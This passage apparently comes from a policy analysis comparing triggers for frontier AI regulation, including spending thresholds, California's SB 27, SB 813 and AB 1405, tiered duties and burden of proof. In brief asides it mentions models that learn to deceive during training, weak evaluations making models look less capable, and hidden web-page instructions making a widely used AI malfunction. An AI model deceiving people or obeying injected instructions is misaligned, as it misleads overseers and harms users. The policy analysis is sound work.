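A developer-based law also doesn't need to define what counts as a new model. Under a model-based law, someone must decide whether an update to an existing model is big enough to require a new report. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose instead that each covered company report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in anything it trains, stores or runs.

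A company knows its own budget, so it can easily tell in advance whether the law will apply. Outsiders would find it harder to tell, because even companies that publish their total research spending seldom report frontier AI spending separately. A company could also divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one, such as the common control tests in banking, and that with so few firms at the frontier, such a split would be obvious.

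The biggest weakness of a spending trigger is that it misses a cheap but dangerous model. Adjusted for cheaper hardware, Clark's 2024 estimate implies that a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $62 million in 2026. A company with a research budget of $900 million could pay for more than a dozen such runs and remain exempt. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no "very good answer" for a world in which dangerous abilities have spread well beyond the leading firms. They would strengthen critical infrastructure against attack, and they think the leading firms would still need rules of their own. Their trigger is therefore better suited to learning about new dangers early than to containing dangers that have already spread.

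### California's SB 27

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, a bill with a similar trigger, on December 7, 2026. Its strictest rules would apply to any "very large frontier developer", meaning one that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the past 12 months, including computing and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations.

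This description comes from *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who want the bill to pass and have advised the Secure AI Project, one of its sponsors. They have little reason to exaggerate the bill's faults, so their criticisms deserve more weight than their praise.

From April 2027, the bill would cap the share of computing that these companies may use for frontier research. It would also make them wait before using a new model to automate that research. The bill doesn't yet specify the cap or the length of the wait. The companies would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing among research, reducing risks and serving customers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

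Lifland and colleagues describe several ways around the bill:

- Only research on models above 10^25 operations counts toward the $1 billion. If a company spent $3 billion on research but devoted $2.2 billion of it to smaller models, its total would be $800 million and it would escape the strictest rules.
- A covered company could do its restricted research with models below 10^25 operations, because the cap and the waiting period don't apply to them.
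- A startup could use a large developer's newest model for AI research without waiting, and the results might find their way back to the developer.
- Each developer could choose how to count its computing, and would have reason to pick the method that gives the lowest share for research.

The exemption for smaller models is the most serious of these. Lifland and colleagues think algorithms are probably improving fast enough that a new model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations would beat the older, larger models a company could use during the waiting period. If so, SB 27 would have the same problem as a pure compute threshold, even though it also uses spending as a criterion.

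Independent verification of the reports would also start late, in October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator would have no power to audit companies before then. The bill is a first draft, so legislators can still change all of this.

### Position relative to the best models

A relative trigger covers models that are close to the best ones at the time. The Center for Data Innovation cites the EU AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities as an example.

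Legislators could apply the same idea to compute. Suppose a law covered every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. If that run took 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 10^26. If the largest run grew fivefold in a year, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26 without a vote. The law would still cover only the largest models, but it would leave out most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. A law that compared test scores instead would include them, but it is difficult to run tests fairly.

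A relative trigger gives developers the least advance notice. A developer that starts training in March can't know what its rivals will release by September, so it can't tell whether its model will end up near the top. Outsiders can't fully check the ranking, because the best model may be unreleased. A developer could also make its model look weaker than it is by testing it halfheartedly. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that any law triggered by dangerous abilities gives companies a reason not to look for them, and the same applies to a ranking based on those abilities.

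The most important objection to a relative trigger is that a model doesn't become harmless when better ones are released. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest practice network in all 12 attempts. If dozens of models are better by 2028, a relative trigger would no longer cover a model as capable as Astra. Supporters of the trigger could reply that companies will by then be using the better models to protect their networks. That is plausible for hacking but less so for biological weapons, since vaccines take longer to produce and distribute than software updates. Legislators could keep covering any model that matches one already found to be dangerous, but the law would then have a capability threshold as well.

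### Uses and users

A use-based law applies when someone uses AI for a particular purpose, such as hiring or lending. Texas legislators seriously considered one, HB 1709, until March 2025. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that at least a dozen states have proposed bills with the same basic framework. HB 1709 would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions materially affect people's access to jobs or to services such as banking and healthcare.

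For harms like discrimination, a trigger based on use matches the risk well, because a biased hiring tool does harm when an employer uses it. The employer also knows in advance what it will use the tool for, and rejected applicants can complain. However, an employer could try to avoid the law by claiming that the tool only advises and a person decides.

HB 1709 made this harder by defining a decision very broadly, but that also increased the burden. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a company advertising a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the ad. They accept that a court might have rejected this reading as absurd. Still, use-based rules put much of the work on businesses that can't inspect the models they buy.

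Use-based rules also miss harm that happens before a model is released. A law about how customers use a model, whether for hiring, lending or anything else, would not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, which happened during a test. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users can generally do little to detect or fix this.

Legislators could instead count users. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the AI Act includes the number of users among its criteria for designating a model. The number of users is a reasonable guide to how far a fault could spread. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe an AI system that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies rely on. An attacker who hid instructions in web pages could make it malfunction in many places at once, even if the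 model had no catastrophic abilities.

The number of users is a much weaker guide to the risk from weapons, since one malicious user may be enough. A developer also can't be sure before launch how popular its model will be. Outsiders could check the records of an online service, but nobody can count everyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer. A company could keep its official count low by selling through other companies' apps, and a model that only its developer uses has almost no users.

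### Combining triggers

Legislators can require a company to meet several conditions, or cover any company that meets one of them. Suppose that a compute trigger and a spending trigger each cover 80 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones, and that their mistakes are independent:

| Rule | Dangerous models covered | Safe models covered |
|---|---|---|
| One trigger alone | 80% | 10% |
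| Both conditions required | 64% | 1% |
| Either condition enough | 96% | 19% |

A rule that requires both conditions exempts more safe models than a rule that requires only one, but it also misses more dangerous ones. The differences would be smaller in practice, because the companies that spend the most also tend to train the largest models. Either rule could miss a cheap, dangerous model from a small company.

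SB 27 requires both conditions, so a company can escape its strictest rules by avoiding just one. SB 1047 also had two conditions, compute and cost. Hyperdimensional, Ball's newsletter, noted that as computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so the cost condition has the advantage of raising the threshold without anyone amending the law.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss a law that would cover a whole company, including its smaller models, if one of its models is above a threshold. If SB 53 worked this way and Anthropic had trained one model above 10^26 operations, the duty to report incidents could extend to break-ins by its smaller models. But such a law would not cover a company whose models are all below the threshold.

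### Duties that rise in steps

With a single threshold, a small difference in measurement can have large consequences. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year. A developer whose largest model goes from 9.9 × 10^25 to 1.01 × 10^26 operations would owe the whole amount at once. If legislators divided the duties into four equal steps, crossing each one would add $2.5 million. Misjudging which side of a line a developer is on would do less damage, and the developer would gain less from staying just below it. Steps also fit the earlier calculation about the harm from errors, in which cheap duties make sense at a lower probability of danger than expensive ones.

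SB 53 already has two tiers, because its stricter duties apply only above the revenue threshold. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on the same day as SB 27. AB 1 would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It would also place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers. If both bills passed, SB 27's very large developers would form a third tier.

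The main objection is that every step can depend on the same bad proxy. Under this arrangement, a company whose only model took less than 10^25 operations to train would be below the lowest step, however dangerous the model was. More steps also give companies more thresholds to dispute.

The duties at the top step can also be too weak. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that a company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model it has already released has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. Legislators could add such a duty for the largest developers while asking small ones only to register and report serious incidents.

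### Making the developer show that a model is safe

When tests can't settle whether a model is dangerous, the burden of proof determines whether the developer can release it. The developer can go ahead if a regulator must show that the model is dangerous, but has to wait if the developer must show that it is safe.

In its October review of Anthropic, METR thought the risk was probably low but couldn't rule out misalignment based on Anthropic's evidence. A regulator that had to prove a serious risk would have struggled to block Anthropic's models on that evidence. If Anthropic had instead been required to rule out misalignment with confidence, it could not have released them.

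The EU already puts a burden of proof on developers above its compute threshold, but only to show that their model doesn't belong in the stricter category. ARI says no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. AB 1, as Newsweek describes it, would come closer, because it would require developers to assess and address severe threats before using a model internally or releasing it. Its effect would depend on what counts as addressing a threat.

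Defenders of this approach can argue that the developer has the model, the data and most of the experts, so it is in the best position to produce evidence. A developer that can't release a model without good evidence also has a reason to pay for better tests.

Today's tests can't prove safety, so a strict burden of proof could amount to a ban. To rule out a success rate above 0.1 percent on even one kind of task, a developer would need to see the model fail roughly 3,000 times in a row, as calculated earlier. A large company might manage this for a few abilities, but a university probably couldn't.

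Legislators could ask for less evidence when a mistake is easier to correct. A developer might need only moderate evidence to offer a model to a few vetted customers, and much stronger evidence to publish the weights, which it can't take back. Legislators would still need a trigger to decide which developers must provide this evidence, because it makes no sense to demand a safety case from every student who trains a small model.

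### Independent verification

Regulators could rely on outside experts to check a developer's evidence. California enacted two laws on such experts on September 9, 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text of the first, which works as follows:

1. By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency develops criteria for designating "independent verification organizations".
2. An organization applies by describing its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use.
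3. A developer can hire a designated organization at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.
4. The organization reports each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any changes that affect its independence.

SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire an auditor. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The 2025 version would have given certified developers a defense against some lawsuits, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Dropping that defense was sensible, since a developer could have used a weak test as legal protection.

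The other law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, unregistered people can't sell audits of whether a company has the controls that state law requires. According to CalMatters' summary, *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the bill also barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterward.

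Auditors don't need better science to check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, kept proper records and counted its spending correctly. Judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon is much harder. Financial auditors have shared accounting rules, but California's verification organizations will propose their own methods. Two competent organizations could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a developer could hire the one more likely to favor it.

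To prevent this, the state would need agreed definitions of dangerous abilities, minimum standards for elicitation, and tests with known error rates. Until researchers can measure those error rates, the agency can check an applicant's qualifications and finances but can't easily tell whether the applicant's methods work.

Verification can also be expensive and depend on the company under review. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 in credits for running AI models, according to the California Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. OpenAI provided the credits for free, and the investigators used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. Under AB 1, the state would assign evaluators so that developers couldn't choose who checks them, but the evaluators would have the same imperfect tests.

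Lawfare discusses a self-regulatory organization whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. Critics worry that the industry would capture it or that its rules would be stifling. The government would still have to define "frontier developer" to determine who must join.

### The triggers compared

| Trigger | Tracks the risk? | Clear in advance? | Can outsiders check? | How to game it | Main burden |
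|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, for comparison | Roughly, and less well over time | Yes | With difficulty | Use smaller or distilled models | Developers of large models |
| Developer's spending | Well for new dangers; misses cheap models | Yes | With access to accounts | Split or relabel spending | A few rich companies |
| Position relative to the best models | Well for new dangers; drops older ones | No | Only with access to unreleased models | Test halfheartedly | Leading developers |
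| Type of use | Well for harms in use; misses harm before release | Usually | Often | Claim that a person decides | Many ordinary businesses |
| Number of users | Well for widespread faults; poorly for weapons | Not before launch | For online services, but not downloads | Sell through other companies | Popular services |
| Spending and compute together (SB 27) | Well for large developers; misses cheap models | Mostly | Not independently until October 2028 | Do research on models below 10^25 operations | A few rich companies |
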